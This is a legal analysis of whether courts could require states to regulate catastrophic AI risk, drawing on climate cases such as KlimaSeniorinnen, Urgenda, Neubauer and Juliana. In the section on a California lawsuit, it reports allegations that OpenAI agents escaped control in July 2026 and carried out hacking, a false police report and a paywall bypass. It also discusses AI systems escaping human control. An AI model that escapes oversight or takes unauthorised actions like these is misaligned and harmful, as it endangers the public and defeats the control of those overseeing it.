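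The United States is not a party to the American Convention or subject to its Court's jurisdiction, and Canada, which also has some AI developers, has never joined the Convention either. But the 2025 opinion also interprets the 1948 American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, which the Inter-American Commission applies to every member of the Organization of American States, including the United States. *Inter-American Court Links Climate Crisis to Human Rights*, by AIDA, an environmental law group that welcomed the opinion, describes the opinion as authoritative for all members. The United States has long maintained that the Declaration does not bind it, so the opinion would give a claimant an argument but probably not an enforceable judgment.

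The African Charter covers almost the whole continent, but fewer than ten states currently let individuals and campaign groups bring cases directly to the African Court. Côte d'Ivoire withdrew its permission in 2020, while the *Probo Koala* case was pending. No leading frontier developer trains its models in Africa or in a Latin American state that accepts the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction.

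These courts could still rule on how AI reaches people in their own regions. La Oroya's smelter had an American owner, but Peru was responsible because the smelter operated there. A Brazilian court or regulator that ignored an American company's dangerous model on the Brazilian market could expose Brazil to a similar finding. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also treats its advisory opinions as a mandatory reference for national judges, who must check domestic law against them. But while Peru could regulate a smelter on its own territory, Brazil could close its market to a model and still be unable to protect its people from a system that escaped in California.

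## Who could bring a claim, and against which state?

Human rights courts do not let people sue on behalf of the public at large, a type of claim known as an *actio popularis*. Article 34 of the European Convention requires applicants to claim to be the "victim" of a breach. The Human Rights Committee has a similar rule, which defeated several of the nuclear claims.

A claimant must also choose a state that owes them protection. This is a serious obstacle for claims about AI risk, because most frontier developers are based in the United States or China and most of the people at risk live in neither country.

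### Victims of a future danger

The European Court of Human Rights set out its general rules on victims in *KlimaSeniorinnen* before making new ones for climate change. A direct victim is someone the breach has personally affected, and an indirect victim is usually a close relative. The Court also recognises potential victims. Some of them must change their behaviour or risk prosecution under an existing law. Others fear a future breach, and the Court accepts them only in "highly exceptional circumstances" because, in principle, it can examine a breach only after it has happened. They must produce "reasonable and convincing evidence" that a breach is likely to affect them personally, and suspicion or conjecture is not enough.

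Anyone who complained about catastrophic AI risk today would be in this last group. Even the worried forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study mostly thought a catastrophe was unlikely. A claimant could answer that the breach is the government's failure to regulate, which has already occurred, and that a disaster would only be its result. This is reasonable, but the claimant would still have to show that the failure affects them personally.

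The difficulty would largely disappear after a first disaster. Bereaved relatives would be indirect victims, and the Court said that its strict climate test does not apply to complaints about a specific loss someone has already suffered.

### The two rules for climate cases

Because climate change affects everyone to some degree, the judges worried that admitting every claimant would let anyone use the courts to change general policy, which would upset the separation of powers. They also worried that admitting too few could let even an obvious government failure escape review. They wrote one rule for individuals and another for associations.

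An individual must show two things:

1. a high intensity of exposure, meaning that the consequences of the government's action or inaction, or the risk of them, are significant for that person;
2. a pressing need for individual protection, because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are absent or inadequate.

The Court called this threshold "especially high", and the four Swiss women did not reach it. The judges accepted that heatwaves had affected the women's quality of life. But none had a critical medical condition that precautions available in Switzerland could not relieve.

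To bring a claim, an association must meet three conditions. It must be lawfully established in the country or entitled to act there. Its statutes must commit it to defending the human rights of its members or of other affected people there. It must also be genuinely qualified to act for, and representative of, people who face specific threats from climate change to their lives, health or well-being. Those people need not individually qualify as victims.

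The judges favoured associations partly because climate cases are complicated and expensive, and joining together may be the only way for people with little political influence to be heard. These reasons apply equally to AI. But the judges also relied on a survey of national laws about environmental claims and on the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that gives environmental groups wide access to the courts. AI campaigners have no comparable treaty.

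### Does a danger to everyone leave no victims?

Villagers poisoned by a factory can complain to the European Court of Human Rights, but no particular individual can complain when a government's neglect endangers a whole population, although the harm is far greater. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* (2026) calls the Court's position paradoxical in light of its earlier cases, and unfair to individuals who have no suitable association to act for them. In *Climate Protection before the European Court of Human Rights*, Winter (2024), who was counsel for groups that intervened in the climate cases, points out that Germany's Constitutional Court is more generous to individuals. The EU's Court of Justice is stricter than the European Court of Human Rights, because it requires a claimant to be affected in a way that other people are not.

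Critics also ask how an association can represent people who could not complain for themselves. Darian Pavli, a judge of the Court, defends the arrangement in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026). He compares it to the class actions that many countries allow in consumer and competition law, where many people each suffer a small part of a large harm. This is a good answer for climate change, but it does not help with AI unless the Court also lets associations sue in AI cases. The Court refused to let them sue over toxic waste in *Cannavacciuolo*.

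Pavli says individual claims are for people who face "more than average or 'manageable'" adversity. In a heatwave, the people in above-average danger are usually also the ones who cannot manage it, because they are the frailest. If an AI system escaped human control, the danger to each person would be average, but nobody could manage it by taking precautions at home. Read literally, the requirement of a pressing need might be easier to meet for AI than for heat.

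The Court would probably resist that reading. In 2024 it declined to apply a looser test for potential victims because the test would cover virtually anybody and so "not work as a limiting criterion". A lawyer would therefore look for an unusually vulnerable claimant. A patient on a ventilator at home is more at risk than most people from an AI failure that cuts off electricity, as is someone with a weak immune system from an AI-assisted epidemic. Such claimants would avoid the paradox but would still have to prove that the event was likely.

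### How the rules have worked since 2024

None of the individuals in the climate cases the Court had heard by early 2026 passed the test, according to Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR’s Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* (2026). One Italian complained of allergies, breathing problems and nightmares after floods in Matera, but supplied no medical certificate. Another described severe anxiety about storms and life in a warming world and supplied three certificates, but the Court found that they did not establish a connection between her complaint and the conditions they described. A claim based on fear of AI, even sincere fear, would probably fail for similar reasons.

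The claimants in *Engels and Others v. Germany* failed for much the same reason as the Swiss women. *The ECtHR's Take on Victim Status and its Recent Climate Change Cases* (Kınık, 2025) reports that in *Greenpeace Nordic* the Court let the association bring a claim but not the individuals. *Collective Action in Human Rights Climate Claims* (Peters, 2026) attributes the growing number of inadmissible climate cases largely to the Court's strict reading of who is a victim.

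An association's claim can also fail. In *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria*, the environmental group Global 2000 said that it represented the interests of the general public, but the Court found it unclear whether the group had a dedicated purpose of defending human rights against climate change. The ECHR Blog (2025) concludes that associations must submit information about their status and the people they represent. A campaign group that claimed to speak for humanity about AI would make the same mistake as Global 2000. It would do better to have a membership list and suitable statutes before it first wrote to a minister.

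The next important case is *Müllner v. Austria*, which the Court had not decided by mid-2026. Mr Müllner has a form of multiple sclerosis that impairs his movement more severely in hot weather, so doctors can document how each heatwave affects him. If he wins, the judgment will show that an individual can meet the threshold, but a claimant in an AI case would have no symptoms to document.

### Can anyone represent people not yet born?

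The European Court of Human Rights said in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that states owe their legal obligations to living people within their jurisdiction. It also accepted that future generations will bear a growing burden from climate change and have no say in today's decisions, and treated this as a reason for judges to review climate policy and for associations to have standing. The Swiss association's statutes commit it to acting for future generations as well as its members. The Court did not object to this, but it gave the association standing because the association represented living people. Concern for future people can therefore strengthen someone else's claim, but future people cannot be claimants.

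This limit matters less for AI than it seems to. A child born in 2026 will be 74 in 2100, so an association of young people could complain about most of the dangers that forecasters discuss. Winter thinks the Court's reasoning would allow children to bring a collective climate action. Unlike severe climate change, which would harm people born after it, human extinction would leave no later generations, and people who never exist have no right to life for a state to breach. A court would have to focus on the many people the catastrophe would kill.

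### Does a state owe protection to people abroad?

Under Article 1 of the European Convention, states must secure rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction". Six young people from Portugal tested the limits of this phrase by bringing a complaint against Portugal and 32 other countries. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights conceded that states have ultimate control over the emissions produced on their territory, that these emissions harm people elsewhere, and that climate change is "of a truly existential nature for humankind".

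The Court nevertheless held unanimously that only Portugal had jurisdiction over the applicants. A state's jurisdiction normally stops at its border. The main exceptions are when a state controls territory abroad or its agents control a person there. The applicants had proposed a new test, under which control over their *interests* would be enough. The judges replied that this would let almost anyone in the world sue any European state over its emissions, and that the seriousness of a danger cannot create jurisdiction. They added that nobody would go unprotected, because each state must answer for its own share.

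A claimant could try to distinguish AI from climate change. The Court limited its ruling to climate change and left open cases of "more localised transboundary environmental harm". It also relied on emissions having countless everyday sources, which frontier AI does not have. The argument that nobody goes unprotected is weaker for AI, because every country has emissions it can cut, while most have no frontier developer to supervise. But harm from an escaped system could spread anywhere, which could create the kind of unlimited liability that worried the judges.

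The Court repeated its refusal in both Italian cases in 2025. It noted that neither applicant had made specific arguments about jurisdiction, which, according to Columbia Law School, one could read as an invitation to try again. Winter would replace the territorial rule with the principle that a state's duties extend as far as its power to intervene. To prevent unlimited claims, he suggests limits such as requiring the harm to be catastrophic and inescapable. His approach would fit AI very well, but no European judge has adopted it.

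People in Europe may have a partial way round the problem. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court accepted that a state may have to answer to its own residents for emissions produced abroad in making the goods it imports. By analogy, France might have to answer to people in France for the American AI models it allows on its market.

Other human rights bodies interpret jurisdiction much more broadly. The Human Rights Committee says in paragraph 22 of General comment 36 that states must regulate activities on their territory that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the right to life of people outside it. This expressly includes the activities of companies based there. Paragraph 63 extends a state's duties to everyone over whose enjoyment of the right to life it has "power or effective control", which is close to the test that the Portuguese applicants unsuccessfully proposed.

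In Advisory Opinion 23, the Inter-American Court held that people harmed across a border are under the jurisdiction of the state where the harm began, if that state had effective control over the activity that caused it. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child took a similar approach in *Sacchi* (2021), where sixteen children complained about the emissions of Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. The Committee held that these states could owe duties to children abroad, because they controlled the sources of the emissions and could foresee the harm. It accepted the children as victims but dismissed the case because they had not gone to the national courts first.

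In *Duarte Agostinho*, the European Court considered both rulings and declined to follow them, saying that they rest on a notion of jurisdiction that its own case law does not recognise.

| Body | What a state must control | Frontier AI states it could hear a complaint about |
|---|---|---|
| European Court | Territory or the person, with narrow exceptions | Britain and France |
| Human Rights Committee | The person's enjoyment of the right to life | France, from individuals; the United States and Britain, only from other states |
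| Inter-American Court | The activity that causes the harm | None |
| Committee on the Rights of the Child | The source of the harm | France |

Under Article 2 of the Covenant, a state owes duties to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States says that "and" means both conditions must apply, so it would owe nothing under the Covenant to a person in Nairobi harmed by a company in San Francisco. The Committee reads the phrase as covering people who meet either condition, since a state could otherwise commit violations abroad that the Covenant forbids at home. The International Court of Justice has also held that the Covenant applies when a state exercises jurisdiction abroad.

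That reply is strong against a government that detains people on foreign soil, but weaker for AI, because the company's foreign victims may never have contact with any American official. The United States could also cite *Duarte Agostinho*, in which 17 judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected a similar idea.

### A French association against France

An association of 3,000 people living in France might claim that the state has failed to protect them from loss of control over AI. Jurisdiction would be no problem, but the association would have to go through the French courts before applying to the European Court. The Portuguese case shows how seriously the Court takes this rule. The six applicants had applied directly to it, so even their complaint against Portugal was inadmissible. The judges listed the remedies available in Portuguese law and held that mere doubts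 about the chances of success do not excuse a claimant from trying them.

The rule makes sense because national judges can hear the experts and establish the facts, which are disputed in the case of AI. But the Swiss women waited more than seven years for their judgment, which would be too long for a claimant who feared a disaster within three years.

In Strasbourg, the association would probably lack standing. It has no life of its own to protect, as the ordinary rules require, and the Court has not extended the climate exception to other dangers. Members could join the claim in their own names, but they would have to qualify as potential victims. If the Court did extend the exception, the association would still have to show a real and imminent risk to life, or rely instead on the right to private and family life.

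If the French courts refused to consider the case, the association might complain that it was denied a hearing, as the Swiss association did successfully. Winter notes that the right to a hearing does not normally cover a demand for new legislation. The association would have a better chance if it asked France to apply existing rules.

### A Kenyan resident against the United States

Paragraph 22 closely fits this claimant's case, because an American company's activity endangers her life and the American government could regulate it. But the Human Rights Committee cannot hear individual complaints against the United States, so it would never reach the argument about the word "and". American courts would be little help, because when the Senate approved the Covenant, it declared that the Covenant's main articles are not directly enforceable there.

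A claimant against the United States could petition the Inter-American Commission, which accepts petitions from people of any nationality about any member of the Organization of American States. The claimant would have to try the American courts first, persuade the Commission to apply the reasoning of Advisory Opinion 23 to a danger outside the environment, and show that the danger affected them personally. The most the claimant could get is a recommendation, based on a declaration that the United States does not consider binding.

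Her prospects would be better if the developer were French, because she could then complain to the Human Rights Committee. If she were under 18, she could also rely on *Sacchi* before the Committee on the Rights of the Child. Either way, she would first have to bring her case in the French courts from Kenya, and then convince the committee that she was a victim.

### One state against another

Under Article 41 of the Covenant, a state can complain to the Human Rights Committee that another state is not fulfilling its obligations, provided both have accepted the procedure. The United States and New Zealand have accepted it, but China, France and Kenya have not.

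New Zealand could bring a complaint without being a victim itself. It would not have to win the argument about people abroad, because it could complain that the United States was failing to protect Americans, who live on American territory and are covered by the Covenant even on the US government's reading. The dispute about private companies would remain, and the Committee would still need to be satisfied that every effective remedy in the American courts had been tried.

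New Zealand would begin by writing to the American government, which must reply within three months. If they did not settle the matter within six months, either could refer it to the Committee. The Committee would hold closed meetings and offer to help them reach a friendly solution. If they did not reach one, its report would contain only a brief statement of the facts and the two governments' submissions. If both states agreed, the Committee could then appoint a five-member conciliation commission, whose conclusions would not be binding either.

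The claim would therefore get further than the other two, but it would still end without a ruling that anyone had breached the right to life. New Zealand would at least be entitled to a written explanation of how the United States protects its own population from catastrophic AI risk. No state is known to have used the procedure, probably because accusing another government strains diplomatic relations and brings little benefit.

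## Could national courts impose the duty first?

Claimants must try the national courts before going to Strasbourg, so a national judge will probably be the first to decide whether a state has to regulate AI developers. On climate change, Dutch, German and Belgian courts had all ruled against their governments before the European Court decided *KlimaSeniorinnen* in 2024. As NHRI, Norway's national human rights institution, explains, states have the primary responsibility for securing Convention rights, so their courts are unlikely to wait for Strasbourg to rule. They can also apply their own constitutions and civil codes, which sometimes protect claimants more than the Convention does.

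### A Dutch order to cut emissions

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, asked the courts to make the state cut greenhouse gas emissions to 40 percent, or at least 25 percent, below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. In 2015 it won an order for a 25 percent cut, which an appeal court upheld in 2018. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld the order in December of that year.

The legal basis was Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention, which protect the right to life and the right to private and family life. The judges rejected the government's argument that climate change was too general and too global a danger for either article. In their view, a risk is "immediate" if it directly threatens people, however far off the harm may be, and the state's duty can cover a whole population. They also invoked the precautionary principle and held that a "sufficiently genuine possibility"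 that the danger will occur is enough to require suitable measures.

A claimant in an AI case would want to quote all of this, but it carries less weight than it did in 2019. Dutch judges have to interpret the Convention as the European Court does, and in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that court required a threat to life that is close in time. A Dutch claimant would now be safer relying on Article 8.

The evidence was unusually favourable to Urgenda. The state accepted that climate change was dangerous and disputed only how fast to act. In 2007 the IPCC published a scenario in which developed countries cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent by 2020, and UN climate conferences repeated that range for years. The Netherlands aimed for 30 percent until 2011, and in 2009 a minister wrote that a cut below that range would not be a credible path to limiting warming to two degrees. The government then lowered its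 target to 20 percent, as part of an EU target, without giving a scientific reason. It promised to catch up after 2020 but could not show how.

The judges acknowledged that the range was not binding and that dividing the work between countries is mainly a matter for politicians, so a court may impose a figure only in "clear-cut cases". They chose the bottom of the range and left the state free to decide how to reach it.

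### Germany and the freedom of the young

Germany's Climate Change Act of 2019 required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030 and aimed for climate neutrality by 2050. It left the emissions path after 2030 for the government to set in 2025. Young people, residents of islands and coastal areas, two environmental associations and people living in Bangladesh and Nepal complained to the Constitutional Court in the case known as *Neubauer*.

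The German Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the right to life obliges the state to protect people from climate change, but found no breach (*Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*, 2021). A legislature breaches that duty only if it does nothing, adopts measures that are plainly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or falls significantly short of the goal. Germany had joined the Paris Agreement and set targets. It could also reduce the remaining danger to health with measures such as flood protection and greener cities.

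The complainants won on a different argument, about their freedom after 2030. The constitution obliges the state to protect the "natural foundations of life", and parliament had made this concrete by adopting the Paris temperature limits. A temperature limit implies a limited carbon budget. The government's environmental advisers estimated that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. The Act allowed just over 6 billion tonnes by 2030, which would leave less than one billion for all later years. Nearly everything people do causes emissions, so the state would then have to restrict almost every freedom at short notice. Because emissions cannot be reversed, the judges held that the Act already affected the complainants' rights. They did not treat the advisers' figure as exact, but they gave parliament until the end of 2022 to legislate for the period from 2031.

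The associations lost because the German constitution does not let them bring complaints on nature's behalf. The judges left open whether Germany owes any protection to people in Bangladesh and Nepal, since they would have found no breach either way.

### Belgium and South Korea

The Belgian case *Klimaatzaak* combined human rights with ordinary liability for negligence. In 2021 a court of first instance found the authorities negligent but refused to set targets. The Brussels Court of Appeal partly reversed that decision on 30 November 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *From Urgenda to Klimaatzaak* (2023) reports. The appeal court held that the federal state and the Flemish and Brussels regions had breached Articles 2 and 8 of the Convention and the general fault rules in Articles 1382 and 1383 of the old Civil Code, according to The Brussels Times' *Federal, Flemish and Brussels Governments convicted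 for inadequate climate policy*. It cleared Wallonia and ordered the other three to take measures to cut emissions by at least 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030.

Arthur and Ravinthran (2024) note that the court looked more closely at human rights because the claimants had relied on negligence and the Convention instead of EU climate policy. The evidence was scientific and political consensus. The law firm Freshfields quotes the judges as saying that non-binding sources, and even scientific studies on which there is agreement, can help a court interpret the Convention. The judges also held that a claimant keeps a personal interest in a case even if many other people suffer the same damage.

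The Klimaatzaak ruling was only the second in which a court ordered governments to cut emissions by a stated percentage, according to Fieldfisher's *Belgium's Green Awakening*. The judges postponed a decision on financial penalties until they had official emissions figures for 2020 to 2024, according to University College Cork's *VZW Klimaatzaak v Kingdom of Belgium & Others*.

In South Korea, members of a youth climate group, all born between 2001 and 2006, filed the first of four complaints in March 2020. A later group of complainants included very young children and a fetus. The complainants invoked the right to life among other rights, and challenged a law that required emissions to be cut by at least 35 percent from 2018 levels by 2030. The Constitutional Court of Korea (2024) held that this provision did not conform to the constitution, but kept it in force until 28 February 2026 so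 that the legislature could amend it. The court dismissed the complaints about the government's own 2030 target of 40 percent.

The ruling rested on the right to a healthy environment, according to BIICL's *Shifting the Mitigation Burden*. The most important evidence was in South Korea's own law. The country had adopted the goal of carbon neutrality by 2050 after an IPCC report, as the law firm Shin & Kim describes, but it had set no targets for 2031 to 2049. The judges reasoned that the state must take at least minimal measures to protect people's rights and had taken none for those years, according to Asia Business Daily's *All Judges Unanimously Declare*.

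### What a copy for AI would need

| Route | What an AI claimant would need | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | A minimum cut in risk that scientists and governments agree on | Some agreement that the harm could be catastrophic, but no agreed minimum |
| German | A goal in the constitution or a statute, and something finite that present law lets companies use up | Neither, although a developer cannot take back a model it has published |
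| Belgian | Proof that a careful government would have done more by now | Easiest to show where ministers ignored their own advisers |
| South Korean | A law with a long-term goal and a gap in the path towards it | Laws that put duties on companies but do not say how far risk must fall |

Without an agreed target for AI risk, no judge could set a figure like the 25 percent in the Dutch case. But other parts of the Dutch judgment do not depend on a figure. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands said that the state could not "do nothing at all" and may have to show why its policy is adequate. It also said that judges may declare a failure to legislate unlawful, as long as they do not dictate what the legislation should say. A claimant in an AI case would therefore do better to ask for a declaration and a justification of the state's policy than for a numerical target.

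The Dutch state also lost because it had abandoned its own target without a scientific explanation. A government that weakened its AI rules and gave no safety reason would be in a similar position. The United States did something like this in January 2025, when President Trump revoked an order requiring developers to report safety test results. American courts, however, do not apply the European Convention.

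The need for official findings of danger is a smaller obstacle. No government is committed to the International AI Safety Report, but ministers would struggle to disown a warning from a body within their own government, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

The German and South Korean judges held legislatures to goals that the legislatures had chosen. In 2021, in a case brought by the commune of Grande-Synthe, France's highest administrative court similarly ordered the government to do more to meet the climate target in French law. Such rulings give governments an incentive to write modest AI laws, because an ambitious law with a weak plan may be easier to challenge in court. The EU's AI Act aims at a "high level of protection" of health and safety, but it sets no date or measure for this goal that a judge could enforce.

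EU law would also hinder a German claim. The Federal Constitutional Court could test the Climate Change Act against German constitutional rights because EU law did not fully determine the Act's content. The AI Act leaves member states much less freedom, so a German complaint, like a French one, would have the best chance if it concerned research or national security.

Standing is easiest to establish in the Netherlands. Urgenda could not have gone to the Strasbourg court, because it was not a victim, but the Dutch Civil Code let it sue on behalf of all the country's residents. That provision is not limited to environmental cases, so an AI campaign group could use it too. Yet none of the four countries is home to a leading frontier developer. A Dutch judge could order the state to do its part, but the order would mostly concern foreign models on the Dutch market.

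### Recasting Neubauer for loss of control

*Neubauer* is a tempting model for a claim about loss of human control, because the complainants won without proving that the state had failed to protect their lives. The argument might go like this:

1. The state must protect life, so it will have to intervene at some point if AI systems become too dangerous.
2. Present law lets companies build ever more capable systems, and lets hospitals, banks and power grids come to depend on them.
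3. The longer this continues, the harsher the intervention will have to be. A government that acts late might have to shut down data centres, cut off services that people rely on, or search private computers for copies of a dangerous model.
4. Present law therefore already burdens the freedom of the people who will live under those measures, and parliament must plan now to lighten the burden.

Some of the usual obstacles did not stop the German court. It did not matter to the judges that future restrictions would affect virtually everyone in the country, or that they were a decade away. The court also ordered parliament to plan even though the size of the carbon budget was uncertain. A court could likewise ask parliament to say in advance which AI capabilities would trigger stricter rules, and let it choose the thresholds.

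A second version of the argument would start from the right to vote. To support the idea that the constitution protects freedom over time, the judges cited the court's rulings on the eurozone rescue funds. Those rulings protect voters against a parliament that gives away its control over future budgets. A claimant could argue that a parliament gives away far more if it lets AI systems escape human control. But the German parliament itself approved the rescue funds, whereas a private company would be the one to lose control of an AI system.

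The argument has other weaknesses. In *Neubauer* the later restrictions followed from a constitutional duty to protect the climate, a temperature limit and a calculation of the remaining carbon budget. The German constitution has no article on AI, so the first step would rest on the duty to protect life, and the same judges reviewed the state's compliance with that duty leniently. AI also has no obvious equivalent of a carbon budget that runs out. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, but a company can delete a dangerous model unless it has published the model for anyone to download. The argument therefore works best against a law that allows companies to publish very capable models.

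The most serious problem is that *Neubauer* is about restrictions that the state will impose. If an AI system escaped and killed people before any government could react, there would be no such restrictions to challenge. The argument works better for a slow loss of control, which governments could still stop by imposing severe restrictions, than for a sudden one.

For a sudden catastrophe, the part of *Neubauer* that the complainants lost may be more useful. The judges said it would be completely inadequate to let climate change run its course and merely adapt to it. A government that let AI developers do what they liked and prepared only for the emergency would be open to the same criticism. The judges found no breach partly because Germans could protect their health by adapting, which would be impossible in the case of extinction. They also wrote that fundamental rights require protection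 against environmental degradation "of catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions", citing the court's 2010 decision on the particle collider at CERN. But they found that Germany had met this requirement because it had a climate law with concrete targets, and in an AI case Germany would point to the AI Act.

### The California suit against five AI companies

No court appears to have decided a claim against a government over catastrophic AI risk. The closest lawsuit is against companies. On 12 November 2026 four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the Superior Court in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The groups are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

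Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The groups that filed it allege that hundreds of agents took part and that OpenAI took days to notice. Besides the Medicare breach, they list an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico, a false report to the Philadelphia police and the bypassing of a paywall around vote counts in Georgia.

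The groups then cite the companies' own warnings as evidence against them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Google DeepMind published a paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The groups conclude that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems.

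A coalition of nonprofits is seeking an injunction against major AI companies. According to the headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), the coalition wants to stop the development of advanced systems "that proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks". AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026) describes this as a freeze. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so the case was probably still at its first stage in early December.

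Suing companies rather than the government avoids several problems. The US Constitution generally does not oblige the government to protect people from private harm, as the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney* (1989), and American judges dismissed *Juliana*, the best-known climate suit against the federal government. The groups also do not have to show that anyone's life is in danger. Under the Unfair Competition Law a private plaintiff must instead have lost money or property, and in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its resources to counter the practice it complains about. Four of the five companies have their headquarters in California, so the court has direct power over frontier developers, which no human rights court has.

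The break-ins help the groups because the Unfair Competition Law lets them sue over practices that break other laws, and hacking is already illegal. But computer crimes usually require intent, and the companies will say that no human intended the break-ins. A judge might also accept that some testing was reckless but order the companies to keep agents off the internet during tests, rather than freeze development. The companies could add that California's legislature has already considered catastrophic risk and chosen transparency rules, which do not forbid building a model. Under Californian case law, a court may not use the Unfair Competition Law to prohibit what the legislature has decided to permit.

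The plaintiffs could run into the same problem as those who sued the oil company Shell in the Netherlands. In 2021 a court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45 percent, but an appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. The appeal judges agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce emissions but found no scientific consensus on a percentage for an individual company. The Californian groups don't need a percentage if they ask for a complete stop, but they would have to persuade a judge that a weaker order wouldn't be enough.

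The lawsuit could help someone who later sues a government, even though a win for the groups would not establish that any state has a duty to regulate. American plaintiffs can demand a defendant's internal documents before trial, so if the case reaches that stage, the companies may have to hand over test results that outsiders have never seen. A claimant in Europe could then cite any results that became public as evidence of what a careful government ought to have known.

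## Should courts decide such questions at all?

A judge might accept that advanced AI is dangerous, have the power to order the state to regulate it, and still think the decision belongs to parliament. Judge Tim Eicke took this position on climate change in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, where he was the only dissenter on the European Court of Human Rights, as he had been in the Finnish gun case. He agreed with his colleagues about the scale and urgency of the threat but disagreed about the Court's role in dealing with it.

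### Democratic legitimacy

Eicke mainly objected that the majority had made new law. The European Convention contains no right to a healthy environment, and governments have not added one despite repeated requests from the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. Eicke saw this as a deliberate choice that judges may not undo by interpretation. He also thought the Court risked appearing to fault Switzerland because its voters had rejected the 2021 climate law.

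In June 2024 both houses of the Swiss parliament adopted declarations against the *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment. The upper house (Ständerat, 2024) and the lower house (Nationalrat, 2024) called for international courts to protect rights effectively "instead of judicial activism". The lower house, which passed its text by 111 votes to 72, warned that doubts about the Court's legitimacy could weaken human rights protection across Europe. It appealed to the judges to respect the Convention's wording and national democracy, and it wanted the government to report that Switzerland saw no reason to do anything further. In August the government said that it remained committed to the Convention system but already met the judgment's requirements on climate policy, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*.

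The majority had anticipated the objection, writing that courts cannot replace the action that parliaments and governments must take, but that democracy does not mean majority rule "in disregard of the requirements of the rule of law". On this view the court fixes a minimum and the state chooses how to reach it. Wewerinke-Singh (2025), who had intervened in the case, argues in *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* that the Court's refusal to dictate an emissions target eases the concern about the separation of powers. Protecting life is also a legal duty that states accept when they ratify the Convention, so a referendum cannot release them from it.

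This is a good reply to the objection that judges should not review such policies at all. It is a weaker reply to Eicke, who accepted that the Court enforces minimum standards but objected that this one had no basis in the Convention's text. A right-to-life claim about AI would be less exposed to his criticism if it relied on the rules for dangerous industries, which the Court has applied for over twenty years, than if it asked the Court to copy the climate judgment.

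The majority's point that future generations have no say in today's decisions applies to decisions about AI, in which children and foreigners also have no vote. A person in Nairobi cannot vote for the politicians who decide whether to regulate a company in San Francisco. This argument for judicial review is strongest for people abroad, but the European Court has refused to hear most of their claims.

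### Technical competence

Eicke doubted that the Court could handle the evidence. One Swiss report to the UN climate body ran to 297 densely typed pages, and 21 experts covering six specialist areas reviewed an earlier Swiss submission. Neither the Court nor the Committee of Ministers can carry out a similar review, and he considered the Court "ill-equipped and ill-suited" to decide whether a government keeps its targets in line with the best available evidence.

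One answer is to review the process instead of the outcome, as judges do under the procedural duty. Even Eicke, the judge most opposed to the climate ruling, agreed that the Swiss courts had denied the women a hearing. He would have accepted, "at a push", a procedural breach of the right to private life, concerning access to a court and to the information people need to take part in making policy. His position leaves room for a claim that a government kept the public uninformed about AI risk.

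Process and outcome are hard to separate completely, though. A judge who asks whether an assessment is adequate has to know something about what a good one contains. In an AI case, the judge could have to decide whether a government was entitled to rely on a developer's own tests.

### Interests that one lawsuit cannot represent

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller compared some problems to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension everywhere. He called them polycentric and thought courts were bad at solving them, because a judge hears the parties to a case, but the decision affects many others. The majority in *KlimaSeniorinnen* described climate change as "a polycentric issue". Eicke stressed that such cases nearly always affect the rights of people who are not before the court. In a claim against a state over AI, those people would include patients waiting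 for new drugs and the developers who would have to obey the resulting rules.

*Juliana v. United States* was decided largely on this issue. Twenty-one young Americans sued the federal government in Oregon in 2015. They argued that it had violated their constitutional right to a climate capable of sustaining human life by promoting fossil fuels for decades despite knowing the danger. They asked the court to order the government to prepare a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. In January 2020 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the case by two votes to one. Judge Andrew Hurwitz accepted that some of the plaintiffs had shown real injuries and had produced evidence that federal policy contributed to them. But he thought any effective plan would require "a host of complex policy decisions" that belong to the elected branches. He "reluctantly" concluded that the plaintiffs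 had to take their case to those branches or to the voters.

Fuller conceded that almost every dispute is polycentric to some degree, so what matters is how many of the connected issues a court has to settle itself. A court that only sets a minimum standard leaves the government to consult everyone affected and balance their interests. Courts can also hear from more than two sides. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, eight governments and fifteen other interveners or groups of interveners made submissions, and a court could invite every frontier AI developer to do the same.

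### Orders that nobody can enforce

Hurwitz also worried that a judge would have to supervise the government's climate plan for decades. "Any plan is only as good as the court's power to enforce it," he wrote. Eicke made a similar point about Strasbourg, where the governments that lose cases are represented on the body that enforces the judgments. He feared that the ruling would give people false hope and tie officials up in litigation.

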